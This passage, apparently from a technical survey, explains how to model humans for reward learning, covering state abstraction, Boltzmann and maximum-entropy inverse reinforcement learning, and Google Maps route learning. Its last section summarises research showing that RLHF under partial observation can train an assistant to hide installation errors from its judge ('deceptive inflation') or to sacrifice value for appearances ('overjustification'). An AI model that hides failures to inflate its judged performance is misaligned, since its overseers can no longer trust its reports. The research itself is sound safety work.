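| Diagonal to the button | 4 | 20 | press; move beside the button; bump into a wall | 3 |
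| Total | 16 | 80 | | 11 |

When the hand is beside the button, neither bump moves it, but the two bumps count separately because no rotation or reflection turns one into the other.

This reduction works only if the modeller renames the actions along with the states, because a quarter turn changes "right" into "down". With the original names, no two of the 16 states have the same rewards and transitions. For example, moving left from the button's square takes the hand off the button if the square is on the right, but into a wall if it is on the left. Ravindran (2004) developed a general framework for relating one decision process to another by renaming both states and actions in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*.

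If the person's behaviour had the same symmetry as the task, the table for one goal would shrink from 64 free numbers to eight, and an experimenter would need 300 observations instead of 1,600. But the person in the earlier table had a habit of going right first, with probability 0.60, compared with 0.32 for down. The symmetric model has to give both moves the same probability, 0.46, so it mispredicts this person even though it describes the task perfectly.

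### Which simplification the person uses

A human model should merge the states that the person treats alike, which may differ from those a designer would merge. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people simplify a problem before they plan, and whether what they leave out is predictable.

Their participants moved a dot through mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Each maze had fixed walls in the middle and seven obstacles, which changed from maze to maze. The hypothesis was that people plan as if only some of the obstacles were there. If $c$ is the set of obstacles a person keeps in mind, the value of that representation is

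$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - C(c)$$

The plan $\pi_c$ is the best one for a maze that contains only the obstacles in $c$. Its usefulness $U(\pi_c)$ is the return it earns in the real maze, where each step reduces the return by 1, and $C(c)$ is the number of obstacles in $c$. An obstacle is therefore worth keeping in mind only if forgetting it would add more than one step. Seven obstacles make 128 possible sets. To predict how likely people were to have a given obstacle in mind, Ho and colleagues computed the value of each set, assumed that people choose better sets more often, and added up the probabilities of the sets that contained that obstacle.

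In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes and, after each one, rated their awareness of every obstacle on an eight-point scale. Ho and colleagues divided the 84 obstacles into those with a predicted probability above one half and the rest, then made the same division by average awareness. The two divisions agreed more often than expected by chance ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-6}$).

People might remember only what they looked at or passed, so Ho and colleagues designed four mazes in which some obstacles mattered for the plan but lay far from the best route. The obstacles disappeared once the person started moving. Afterwards, 78 participants saw pairs of obstacles and chose which one had been in the maze. The model predicted both their accuracy and their confidence, even after the researchers accounted for the answers of two control groups. In one, 88 people looked at the same patterns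 for equally long while doing an unrelated task. In the other, 80 people followed a trail of crumbs along an earlier participant's path, so they made the same moves without planning them.

In another version, participants had to hover over obstacles with the mouse to reveal them, and the model predicted which ones they inspected and for how long. Ho and colleagues also compared the model with ten other explanations, including standard search algorithms and distance from the route. Across nine measures, removing the model's predictions worsened the statistical fit the most or second most of all the factors.

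Ignoring an obstacle is a way of grouping states. Someone who keeps three of the seven obstacles in mind treats 16 possible mazes as one, since each of the other four could be present or absent. The grouping changes with the start, goal and layout, so no fixed grouping fits a person across tasks. An observer who doesn't account for the grouping can misread mistakes. In an example from Ho and colleagues, a person pulls on a coffee table, forgets about the couch behind them and stumbles over it. Under a human model that assumes people always keep the whole room in mind, the stumble would be evidence that the person doesn't mind hitting couches.

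The experiments are good evidence that people plan with simplified problems, but they measured attention and memory, whereas a human model has to predict actions. Applying the formula also took more computation than planning once in the full maze, because finding the best set of obstacles meant planning once for each of the 128 possible sets. With 20 obstacles, there would be over a million sets. Ho and colleagues leave open how people find good simplifications without this much computation.

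### Grouping by behaviour

Another approach is to work backwards from what a person does and merge the states in which they do nearly the same thing. Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2019), in *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning*, treat this as data compression, with the demonstrator's policy as the data. They would like the fewest groups that still allow a policy about as good as the demonstrator's. Since they know of no efficient way to find them, they minimise a related quantity that limits how bad the result can be:

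$$H(S_\phi) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_s\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_E(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\phi(\cdot \mid \phi(s))\big)\right]$$

The entropy $H(S_\phi)$ is the average number of bits needed to record which group the demonstrator is in. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the demonstrator's action probabilities in a state, $\pi_E$, are from those of the state's group, $\pi_\phi$, and is zero if they are identical. A larger weight $\lambda$ gives accuracy more emphasis relative to compression. The algorithm starts from a random grouping. It moves each state to a group with similar action probabilities, favouring groups the demonstrator visits often, then recalculates each group's action probabilities and repeats.

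The main test was a grid of four connected rooms, with a start in the bottom left corner and a reward of 1 in the top right. The demonstrator followed the optimal policy but made a random move 5 per cent of the time. Putting all the squares in one group lowered the expected return by about 0.45, but two groups were enough for a policy nearly as good as the demonstrator's. With a larger $\lambda$, the algorithm used up to nine groups in the examples shown, which improved the policy only a little. In the Atari game Breakout, a neural-network version compressed the screen into 25 numbers, but it played worse than the demonstrator.

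These results show that a policy may depend on only a small part of the state. But the demonstrators were programs, and people are less consistent. In the four-room test, the algorithm also compressed a policy that was already known in every state, so it did not shorten the 32 years of watching.

*Learning Discrete State Abstractions With Deep Variational Inference* (2020) raises a different objection: groups trained to predict an expert's actions can represent the policies they came from, but a planner cannot use them for new tasks. The paper instead forms groups that predict action values. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, also reject matching behaviour as the test for what an agent built on a language model should remember. They keep whatever preserves success at the task, which reduced the agent's average input by up to 71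 per cent in one environment and 57 per cent in another. This is sensible for an agent whose job is to succeed, but a human model built the same way would lose the person's habits and mistakes, which an observer needs to interpret the person's actions.

### The gas leak

Suppose a person comes home each evening and cooks with probability 0.9, and otherwise orders food. On one evening in a thousand the cooker is leaking gas, but the person doesn't notice, so they still cook with probability 0.9. Merging the states with and without the leak adds nothing to the divergence in the compression objective and lowers the entropy, so it improves the objective no matter how large $\lambda$ is. Merging them is the right choice for predicting what the person will do.

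The person nevertheless values the two states very differently. Say that a leak in a closed kitchen lowers their utility by 1,000, and that opening the windows lowers it by 2 because the room gets cold. An assistant with a gas sensor should open the windows when there is a leak. But merging the states discards the sensor's reading, so an assistant that plans with the merged states has to do the same thing every evening. Opening the windows would prevent an average loss of 1 per evening and cause a loss of 2, so it leaves them shut even when the sensor detects a leak.

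All three rules from Li and colleagues would keep these states apart, because the leak changes both the reward for cooking and the best action for someone who knows about it. However, the rules require the reward function, which an observer is trying to infer. To be safe, the observer could separate any two states that the rules would separate under at least one candidate reward function. But 20 candidates that each add a different yes-or-no distinction can produce over a million groups, so grouping would save little.

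Ho and colleagues' formula doesn't help either. It predicts that the person will keep the leak in mind, because forgetting it has such bad consequences in the real kitchen. Their participants could see the whole maze and had reason to ignore parts of it, but a person who hasn't noticed a leak never decided to ignore it.

Even a person who knows everything can behave identically in states of very different value. Boltzmann-rational choices depend only on the differences between action values, so if a disaster lowers the value of every available action by 1,000, the choice probabilities stay the same. To prove a bound for merging states with similar Boltzmann choice probabilities, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman must therefore also assume that the sums that normalise those probabilities are close, which rules out a large shift shared by all actions.

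One solution is to use two groupings:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \pi_g(a \mid \phi_H(s)) \quad \text{and} \quad R_g(s,a) = r_g(\phi_V(s), a)$$

The map $\phi_H$ merges states that the person does not tell apart when acting, and $\phi_V$ merges states that are worth the same to them. Lang and Forré similarly distinguish what is present in a trajectory from what the person believes is present. An unnoticed gas leak shares a group with a safe kitchen under $\phi_H$ but not under $\phi_V$. Since the person acts the same way in both states, the observer has to learn that leaks are bad from times when the person smells gas and rushes to open the windows, then apply this to unnoticed leaks. This assumes that noticing a leak changes the person's beliefs but not their values, which seems reasonable for gas but less so for, say, discovering a secret.

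In the grid, predicting the person's actions and representing their reward require different groupings. If the person at the controls has the judge's view from below, they can't see which rows the hand and the button are in. When the two appear in the same column, the hand is on the button in two of the four possible states and directly above or below it in the other two. The person presses equally often in all four, although a press earns a reward of 1 in the first two and 0 in the others. A model that merges these four states therefore predicts the person's actions but misrepresents their reward. The three symmetry classes represent the reward exactly, but the class "beside the button" includes both states where the hand looks as if it might be on the button and states where it clearly isn't, and the person behaves differently in the two.

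### Asking a language model what matters

If a person's behaviour cannot show which differences between states matter to them, that information has to come from another source. Recent work uses language models, which have learned from a great deal of writing about what people care about, to choose the relevant features for reward learning.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) taught a robot arm to carry a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. Nineteen numbers describe each state. A language model reads an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop", and marks the numbers that matter for it. Training then penalises the reward function if its output changes when random noise alters one of the other numbers. A reward function that ignores a number gives the same score to all states that differ only in that number, so the language model in effect proposes $\phi_V$.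 In simulation, an earlier method that used the instruction without marking any numbers needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well.

If the language model marks a number that doesn't matter, the learner needs more data, but if it misses one that does, the learner may merge states that the person values differently. With clear instructions, the model found all the relevant numbers, and 79 per cent of those it marked were relevant. With vague instructions such as "Stay away", it found 91 per cent of the relevant numbers, and only 53 per cent of those it marked were relevant. Hwang and colleagues then had a language model compare the demonstration with the shortest path and work out what the person meant. After this step, 71 per cent of the marked numbers were relevant, though the share of relevant numbers found fell to 88 per cent. Deleting the unmarked numbers worked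 poorly with these imperfect marks. The penalty worked better because the demonstrations could still override it.

The gas leak would be a harder test than the simulations, where the instructions described the features that determined the reward. A person who asks for dinner also cares about gas leaks but doesn't mention them, so a language model that marks only what the request requires might leave out the gas sensor.

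*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents a way to find relevant features before anyone states a preference. The researchers give a language model pairs of options and ask for reasons to choose each one. The model condenses the reasons into a short list of dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films. It then compares options on each dimension, and the researchers use the comparisons to find a matching direction in the 4,096 numbers that represent an option. In preregistered experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, ten such dimensions predicted new choices better than random directions did. Letting participants correct the model's guesses about their preferences could improve the predictions.

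*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) reports that combining the reasons behind many pairwise comparisons recovered the relevant features significantly better than asking a language model for them directly. The judges were also language models, so the study shows that the method can recover the features behind a judge's choices, but not that people's choices depend on the same features.

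The dimensions that Wojtowicz and colleagues found for moral dilemmas, films and wines account for only 14 to 17 per cent of the variation between options. Much of the rest is probably irrelevant, like the place of a film's title in the alphabet. But if two options differ only in something the dimensions leave out, the model treats them as equally good, even for someone who cares about the difference. Participants can't correct this, because they can only edit their preferences along these dimensions.

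## Replacing the table with a goal and a planning rule

Merging states leaves fewer rows in the table, but someone still has to fill them in. A program can instead calculate each row when needed, using a reward function that represents the person's goal and a planning rule that specifies how someone with that reward function chooses actions.

### The Boltzmann rule

The most common planning rule makes better actions more likely. Let $Q^*_g(s,a)$ be the optimal action values from before, now for a person with goal $g$. A Boltzmann-rational person takes action $a$ with probability

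$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q^*_g(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q^*_g(s,a')\right)}$$

If $\beta$ is zero, all actions are equally likely. When $\beta$ is large, the person almost always picks the best one. Researchers call $1/\beta$ the temperature because the formula comes from the physics of heat.

Suppose a driver cares only about time and can take a 10-minute route or a 12-minute route, so the two values are −10 and −12. At a temperature of one minute, the driver takes the faster route with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.88. At a temperature of ten minutes, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-0.2})$, or 0.55. The formula depends only on the difference between the values, so at a temperature of one minute it also gives 0.88 for a choice between 100 and 102 minutes, although two minutes probably matter less to most people on such a long trip.

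In the two-by-two grid, the rule replaces the 64 free numbers for the button goal with a single one, $\beta$. With the hand diagonally opposite the button and three steps left, moving right or down can still earn a return of 1, and the other actions earn 0. If $\beta$ is 3, the rule gives right and down a total probability of 0.93, split equally, and the other three actions 0.02 each. This total is close to the person's 0.92 in the earlier table, although the rule misses the habit of going right first. But with the hand on the button and one step left, the rule predicts a press with probability 0.83, whereas the person presses with probability 0.96. Raising $\beta$ to 4.6 corrects this but also raises the total for the two useful moves to 0.98, so a single $\beta$ can't match someone who is more careful about pressing than about moving.

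### Comparing finished trajectories

RLHF applies the same rule to a choice between two trajectories. With only two options, whose values are the returns $G_1$ and $G_2$, the Boltzmann formula becomes

$$\frac{e^{\beta G_1}}{e^{\beta G_1} + e^{\beta G_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\,(G_1 - G_2)\right)}$$

which is the comparison formula from the beginning. It can be solved for the difference in returns. If a person prefers the first trajectory to the second 90 per cent of the time, the odds are 9 to 1, and $\beta(G_1 - G_2)$ is the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. If the same person prefers the second to a third 75 per cent of the time, the odds are 3 to 1. The formula then predicts odds of 27 to 1, or 96 per cent, for the first against the third. A developer can check such predictions against new comparisons.

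The comparisons determine only the product of $\beta$ and the returns, so doubling $\beta$ and halving every return leaves all the probabilities the same. This is harmless if the system only needs to know which policy is best, because halving every return does not change the ranking of the policies.

This human model needs no planning, because the person only judges finished trajectories. The number of states therefore matters much less than in IRL. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that Boltzmann rationality is false in practice. They use it as an optimistic assumption, expecting the problems they find under it to be at least as bad with real people.

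### Choosing among whole routes

Applying the Boltzmann rule one action at a time can give equally good routes different probabilities. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with three equally good routes from A to B. One route is a direct road. The other two share a road to a junction and then separate. At A, the driver has two equally good actions, so each gets a probability of 50 per cent. The direct route therefore has a probability of 50 per cent, while the other two have 25 per cent each because they share the first road.

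Ziebart and colleagues instead made the probability of a whole route depend on its total reward:

$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z}$$

Here $f_\zeta$ lists the features of route $\zeta$, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. The weights $\theta$ are how much the driver values each feature, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Routes with equal rewards now have equal probabilities, so each of the three gets a third. The formula follows from the principle of maximum entropy. Many distributions over routes would match the drivers' average miles of motorway and number of left turns, and this one makes the fewest other assumptions about which routes they prefer.

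A city has too many routes to list, so the algorithm finds the probabilities in two passes. The *backward pass* starts at the destination and calculates, for each place $s$, the sum $Z(s)$ of $e^{\text{reward}}$ over all routes from $s$ to the destination. Suppose the direct road has a reward of $-2$ and each of the other three roads has a reward of $-1$.

- At B, nothing remains to be driven, so $Z(B) = 1$.
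- At the junction, two roads lead to B, so $Z = 2e^{-1}$, or 0.74.
- At A, the road to the junction contributes $e^{-1} \times 0.74 = 0.27$ and the direct road contributes $e^{-2} = 0.14$.

The driver heads for the junction with probability 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about two thirds. The *forward pass* starts at A and uses these probabilities to predict how often drivers use each road. It predicts that about a third take the direct road. If that road is the only motorway and half the recorded drivers took it, the algorithm raises the weight on motorways and runs both passes again. It stops when the predicted averages match the recorded ones.

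Transport economists had been using closely related mathematics. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) show that their "recursive logit" model, in which random influences affect each choice of road, leads to the same backward calculation. But the randomness can have different causes: a driver might take the slower route by mistake, or for a good reason that the data don't show. The equation is the same in both cases, although an assistant should intervene only when the driver is making a mistake.

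Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 transitions between them. The reward function used only 22 features, which described road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. The researchers trained it on about 1,850 trips and tested it on 7,403 others. In 53 per cent of the test trips, the predicted route matched at least 90 per cent of the driver's actual route by distance, compared with 50 per cent for the action-by-action rule and 43 per cent for the fastest route. The training set had fewer than one trip for every 150 road segments, which was too little data to fill in a table of behaviour for this network.

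Later work improved both the calculation and the reward function. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that existing programs only approximated the averages the method needs, and that calculating them exactly gave better rewards. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network.

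### A reward for every road in the world

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) used the 110 million Google Maps trips to apply this approach to a road network with 200 million states. Again, each state is a road segment and each action is a turn onto the next one. The trips came from people using the app's navigation over two weeks. Car trips averaged 9.7 kilometres and about 100 segments.

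At this scale, it matters whether the system learns rewards or behaviour. Write $S$ for the number of segments and $A$ for the number of exits from each. A table of rewards needs one number per turn, or $SA$ numbers, because a steep or unpaved road is equally unpleasant wherever the driver is heading. A table of behaviour needs the probability of each turn for each destination. Any segment can be the destination, so this table needs $S^2A$ numbers. The network has about 360 million permitted turns, so the reward table has that many entries and the behaviour table has about 7 × 10¹⁶. The recordings contain roughly 10 billion moves from one segment to the next, which is nearly 30 for each entry in the reward table but only one for every seven million entries in the behaviour table.

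Learning rewards also lets the system run with little computation. Barnes (2023) explains in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* that Google can calculate the rewards for the whole network in advance and store them. When someone asks for directions, a fast search algorithm finds the route with the highest total reward.

Training is harder because each update to the rewards requires new planning. Barnes and colleagues first divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each, in parallel. A region can't be smaller than a metropolitan area, because the planner has to consider all reasonable routes between a trip's start and end. The reward models did worse in tests outside their own region, which suggests that driving preferences vary by place.

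They then compressed the road graph in two ways. The computer stores the exits from every segment in a grid with equally long rows, so one junction with many exits leaves empty slots in all the other rows. *Splitting* breaks such a junction into several with fewer exits each. *Merging* joins a segment that has only one exit to the segment after it, because the driver has no choice there for the human model to predict.

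| Graph | Segments | Slots per segment | Training steps per second | Exact route match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 124,402 | 4.9 | 0.373 | 45.4% |
| Split | 125,278 | 3.0 | 0.412 | 45.5% |
| Merged | 84,069 | 4.9 | 0.843 | 45.5% |
| Split and merged | 84,944 | 3.0 | 0.993 | 45.5% |

Together, the two changes made training 2.7 times faster, with almost no effect on route quality. Splitting loses no information. Merging adds up the features of the joined segments, which is exact if the reward is a weighted sum of features but approximate if a neural network computes the reward.

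### Planning carefully for ten steps

Barnes and colleagues also introduced a cheaper planning rule, *Receding Horizon Inverse Planning* (RHIP). It allows for many possible routes over the next $H$ steps and assumes that the driver takes the best route after that. With $H = 10$, one update works as follows:

1. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, calculates the value $v^{(0)}(s)$ of the best route from each segment $s$ to the destination, given the current rewards.
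2. The program improves these values ten times. In round $h$, it calculates $Q^{(h)}(s,a) = r(s,a) + v^{(h-1)}(s')$ for each turn, where $s'$ is the segment the turn leads to, and then $v^{(h)}(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q^{(h)}(s,a)$.
3. It gives each turn a probability proportional to $\exp Q^{(10)}(s,a)$.
4. From each segment on the recorded route, it predicts ten steps with these probabilities, then follows the best route to the destination. It adds up how often it expects the driver to use each road.
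5. It repeats this count, but replaces the first predicted turn with the one the driver really took.
6. It raises the reward of roads that appear more often in the second count and lowers the reward of roads that appear more often in the first.

Three older methods are special cases of RHIP. If $H$ is infinite, RHIP is maximum entropy IRL. If $H$ is 1, it is the action-by-action Boltzmann rule, and if $H$ is 0, it always predicts the best route. In the example with three routes, a horizon of one step gives the direct road a probability of one half. A horizon of two steps includes both roads beyond the junction, so the probability falls to one third.

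The researchers chose their settings in nine test cities and then trained a worldwide model for cars, which took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 1.4 years. The recommended route exactly matched the driver's in 49.6 per cent of trips, compared with 42.8 per cent for a baseline that used travel time and hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. This is a strict test, since a typical trip has about 100 segments. Only some of the cities had enough data to test the method for scooters and other two-wheelers. In those cities, it improved on the baseline by 24 per cent.

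These figures may not measure preferences alone. Tran and colleagues object that the evaluation is proprietary and that the platform influenced the recorded routes. All the drivers were using navigation, so some presumably took a road because the app recommended it. Barnes also reports improvements in live experiments with Google Maps users, but gives no figures.

### One parameter for every turn

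Barnes and colleagues compared reward functions of very different sizes. The table shows the results for cars in the test cities, all with RHIP as the planning rule. The hand-tuned baseline matched 42.7 per cent of routes in those cities.

| Reward function | Parameters worldwide | Exact route match | Average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | 3.9 thousand | 45.5% | 3.93 |
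| Neural network | 144 thousand | 46.3% | 3.59 |
| Separate number for each turn | 360 million | 49.3% | 26.75 |
| Neural network plus a number for each turn | 360 million | 50.3% | 2.88 |

The neural network has 37 times as many parameters as the weighted sum but matched only 0.7 percentage points more routes. Giving each turn its own number increased the share of matched routes much more. Training penalised those numbers for moving away from zero, so that turns with little evidence would stay close to the general estimate. So with enough data, a very large explicit table can beat a compact formula, as long as the table lists something that people with different goals share.

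On their own, however, the separate numbers are a poor human model. They work well for identifying the best route, but their score in the last column means they give some real routes an extremely low probability. An observer who used these probabilities in Bayes' rule could become very confident of the wrong goal. Adding the neural network solves most of this problem.

Some of the 360 million numbers also have little to do with preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is almost never closed, so Google Maps sent drivers on a long detour. The model learned a large bonus for that road. In Spokane, it learned a large penalty for a road that the map wrongly showed as open to cars. Both adjustments improve the directions, but they compensate for mistakes in the map, which the method could account for only through the reward function.

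These numbers are also useless for a road built after the trips took place, or for a city without recordings. The features can at least provide an estimate for an unfamiliar road.

### Why a short horizon did better

RHIP with a ten-step horizon trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy IRL and matched slightly more routes. With the best reward function, RHIP matched 50.30 per cent of routes and maximum entropy IRL matched 50.07 per cent, a difference of about 830 trips out of 360,000 ($p = 0.051$). The choice of reward function affected accuracy far more. Barnes and colleagues suggest that RHIP may be closer to how people plan, considering many options for the near future and making only a rough plan after that. The small difference in accuracy is weak evidence for this.

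A numerical problem might explain the difference just as well. Maximum entropy IRL adds up all possible routes, including those that loop. If every segment had three exits and a reward above about −1.1, the number of routes would grow with their length faster than their probabilities shrank. The sum would then be infinite, and the predicted driver would never arrive. Barnes and colleagues found that training became unstable when rewards were close to zero, and they had to choose settings carefully to manage it. RHIP cannot have this problem because it adds up alternatives for only a limited number of steps.

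Short horizons can also help when people really do plan far ahead. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied an expert who plans perfectly with discount factor $\gamma_0$ and a learner who assumes a smaller one, $\hat\gamma$. They proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy's loss compared with the expert's is at most

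$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{S\,|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{2\delta}} \;+\; \frac{\gamma_0-\hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\hat\gamma)}\,R_{\max}$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $N$ is the number of observed actions, and $|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|$ is the number of different policies that could be optimal under $\hat\gamma$. A longer horizon makes more policies possible, so the learner is more likely to fit coincidences in the data, and the first term grows. A shorter horizon ignores more of what the expert cares about, so the second term grows. The best horizon is in between, and it is shorter when data are scarce. Experiments on four tasks showed the same pattern, even though the bound is loose. If $\gamma_0$ is 0.99 and $\hat\gamma$ is 0.9, the second term alone is 90 times $R_{\max}$, while no policy can earn more than 100 times $R_{\max}$.

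This explanation doesn't quite fit the Google study, which had plenty of data. RHIP also takes everything up to the destination into account, whereas a small discount factor makes distant rewards almost irrelevant.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested planning depth more directly, using recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Its method trains several policies on one shared reward function. Each policy adds up the reward over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for the reward after that. A second model sets how much weight each policy gets in each situation.

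| Planning rule | Crossing: actions predicted | Overtaking: actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL, unlimited horizon | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed, short horizon | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mixture of horizons, fixed within an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture of horizons, varying with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |

The last two rows use the same policies, so the gain between them comes from letting the depth vary within an episode. Near a vehicle, the model gave more weight to short horizons for pedestrians and to long ones for drivers, so no single horizon would suit both. Part of the advantage of short horizons may still come from less overfitting, since these data sets are much smaller than Google's. Behaviour cloning, which copies actions without inferring a reward, predicted even more actions correctly, with 68.9 per cent for crossing and 79.4 per cent for overtaking.

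The inferred reward functions changed less than the predictions did. The average correlation between the reward functions from Kim and colleagues' method and those from standard IRL was about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking. Reward functions from two runs of the same method correlated at about 0.8 to 0.9, which means that much of the disagreement appeared even when the planning rule stayed the same.

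### What makes roads easy

Three features of road networks make planning on this scale possible, and most other environments lack at least one of them.

Google already had a map that lists every state and exit, and each turn always leads to the same road. Trips are also local, so the world divides naturally into regions. The environment with 20 on/off switches has only a million states, but any of them is at most 20 flips from any other, so there is no obvious place to divide it. Barnes and colleagues expect RHIP to work wherever a program can quickly find the best plan from each state. But in a kitchen or a Minecraft world, the program would first have to learn what actions do. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) learns a compressed description of the state and a model of how it changes, and plans a limited number of steps ahead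 inside that model. Errors in the learned model can affect the inferred reward, just as errors in Google's map did.

The trips also record where the driver went, which is a large part of the goal, though not how the driver weighs time against comfort. If the destination is unknown, the observer has to infer it with Bayes' rule, as Ziebart, Maas and colleagues did in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008) for taxis partway through a trip.

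A whole day is even harder to model, because people choose several destinations themselves. Tran and colleagues point out that the state must include the time, the money left and any remaining commitments. They also note that someone who seems to like staying at home may have no childcare. They find good evidence that IRL can plan and predict routes on large networks, but little evidence that its rewards carry over to other networks or predict how people respond to real changes, such as a new toll.

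Finally, the planning rule treats drivers as if they knew every road and how long each one takes. This is more plausible than usual when drivers use a navigation app, since the app has data on roads they don't know. Without the app, a driver who has never heard of a short cut and a driver who dislikes it leave identical records, so the algorithm gives the short cut a low reward in both cases.

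## Describing what people believe by features

A planning rule that assumes people know everything cannot distinguish ignorance from dislike. The same difficulty arises when people judge an AI system's behaviour, because they reward what they believe it did. The most direct description of these beliefs assigns a probability to every trajectory that could have produced what the person saw, but it requires an even larger table than a state-level human model. A more compact description lists how strongly the person believes that certain features, such as a security flaw in a program, are present.

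### A probability for every trajectory

Lang and colleagues write the judge's beliefs as a matrix $B$. Each row stands for an observation $o$, which is everything the judge sees during an episode, and each column stands for a trajectory $\xi$. The entry $B(\xi \mid o)$ is the probability the judge gives to $\xi$ after seeing $o$. The return the judge expects is then

$$(BG)(o) = \sum_{\xi} B(\xi \mid o)\, G(\xi)$$

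These expected returns replace the true ones in the comparison formula. If the judge sees everything, each row contains a single 1, so the expected returns equal the true ones.

In the main example, an assistant has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a toolkit that needs the driver. The judge sees only the log. The assistant can install CUDA normally or with an option that discards error messages. The driver is worth 1 and CUDA is worth 10, while a logged failure is worth -5 and a hidden failure is worth -6. Suppose that if the log doesn't mention CUDA, the judge thinks the assistant is equally likely to have never tried to install it or to have hidden a failure.

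| What the assistant did | What the log contains | True return | Return the judge expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped at once | nothing | 0 | −3 |
| Tried CUDA without the driver, hid the failure | nothing | −6 | −3 |
| Tried CUDA without the driver, logged the failure | CUDA error | −5 | −5 |
| Installed the driver, then stopped | driver installed | 1 | −2 |
| Installed the driver, hid a CUDA failure | driver installed | −5 | −2 |
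| Installed the driver, logged a CUDA failure | driver installed, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
| Installed both with normal logging | both installed | 11 | 11 |
| Installed both with errors discarded | both installed | 11 | 11 |

The matrix has a row for each of the five different logs and a column for each of the eight trajectories. The row for "driver installed" has 0.5 in two columns and 0 in the other six.

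### What goes wrong without it

Standard RLHF assumes the judge saw the whole trajectory, so it learns the last column of the table as if it were the true return. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time once the driver is there. With normal logging, the assistant's true return and the judge's expectation of it both average 3.5. With errors discarded, the true return averages only 3 but the judge's expectation averages 4.5, so a policy trained on this feedback discards the errors.

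Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation* because, compared with the best policy, the learned policy looks better to the judge and makes the judge overestimate the return by more. A more suspicious judge would prevent it here, because normal logging would look better to a judge who believed that a missing message had more than a 5/6 chance of meaning a hidden failure.

But a judge's suspicion causes a different problem if CUDA is unlikely to install. If installation succeeds only 10 per cent of the time, the assistant should install the driver and stop, for a return of 1. A judge who sees no mention of CUDA in the log, and is 90 per cent sure that this means a hidden failure, estimates the return at −4.4. Trying CUDA with normal logging has an average return of −2.5, and the judge can see that nothing is hidden, so RLHF prefers it. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*,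 because the assistant gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. They prove that if each trajectory always produces the same observation, one of these two faults must appear whenever RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly optimal over one that is.

The remedy is to include the matrix in training, so that rewards are fitted to reproduce the judge's choices after averaging over the judge's beliefs. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated judge whose beliefs they knew exactly, in two cases of the CUDA example and two of a similar one. Ordinary RLHF learned a suboptimal policy in all four cases, while RLHF with the matrix learned the optimal policy in three.

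The failure occurred when the success rate was 50 per cent and the judge was evenly divided. The assistant still discarded errors, even though the learner had the correct matrix. The last two rows of the table show why. Both successful installations produce the same log, so the learner can infer only the average of their returns from the feedback. If the judge thinks both are equally likely, true returns of 9 with normal logging and 13 with errors discarded would produce the same choices as 11 and 11. With returns of 9 and 13, discarding errors would be the better policy, averaging 4 against 2.5. One of the three successful cases had the same gap in its feedback, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck.

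### Why nobody can write the matrix out

The two-by-two grid has 500 three-step trajectories. In each step, a judge looking from below sees a press, a change of column or neither, so with two possible columns for the button there are 2 × 3³ = 54 observations. The matrix therefore has 500 × 54 = 27,000 entries. For twenty-step episodes, it has about 2.7 × 10²⁴. Most entries are zero because each trajectory produces only one observation, but that still leaves one probability to specify for each of about 3.8 × 10¹⁴ trajectories.

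A rule could generate these probabilities. If the judge reasons perfectly from the evidence, Bayes' rule gives every entry, but the modeller must then know what the judge expected of the assistant before seeing any evidence. In the CUDA example, the judge's suspicion is such an expectation, and it differs from person to person. However, Lang and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small error in the matrix causes only a limited error in the inferred returns if the correct matrix would determine the return function.

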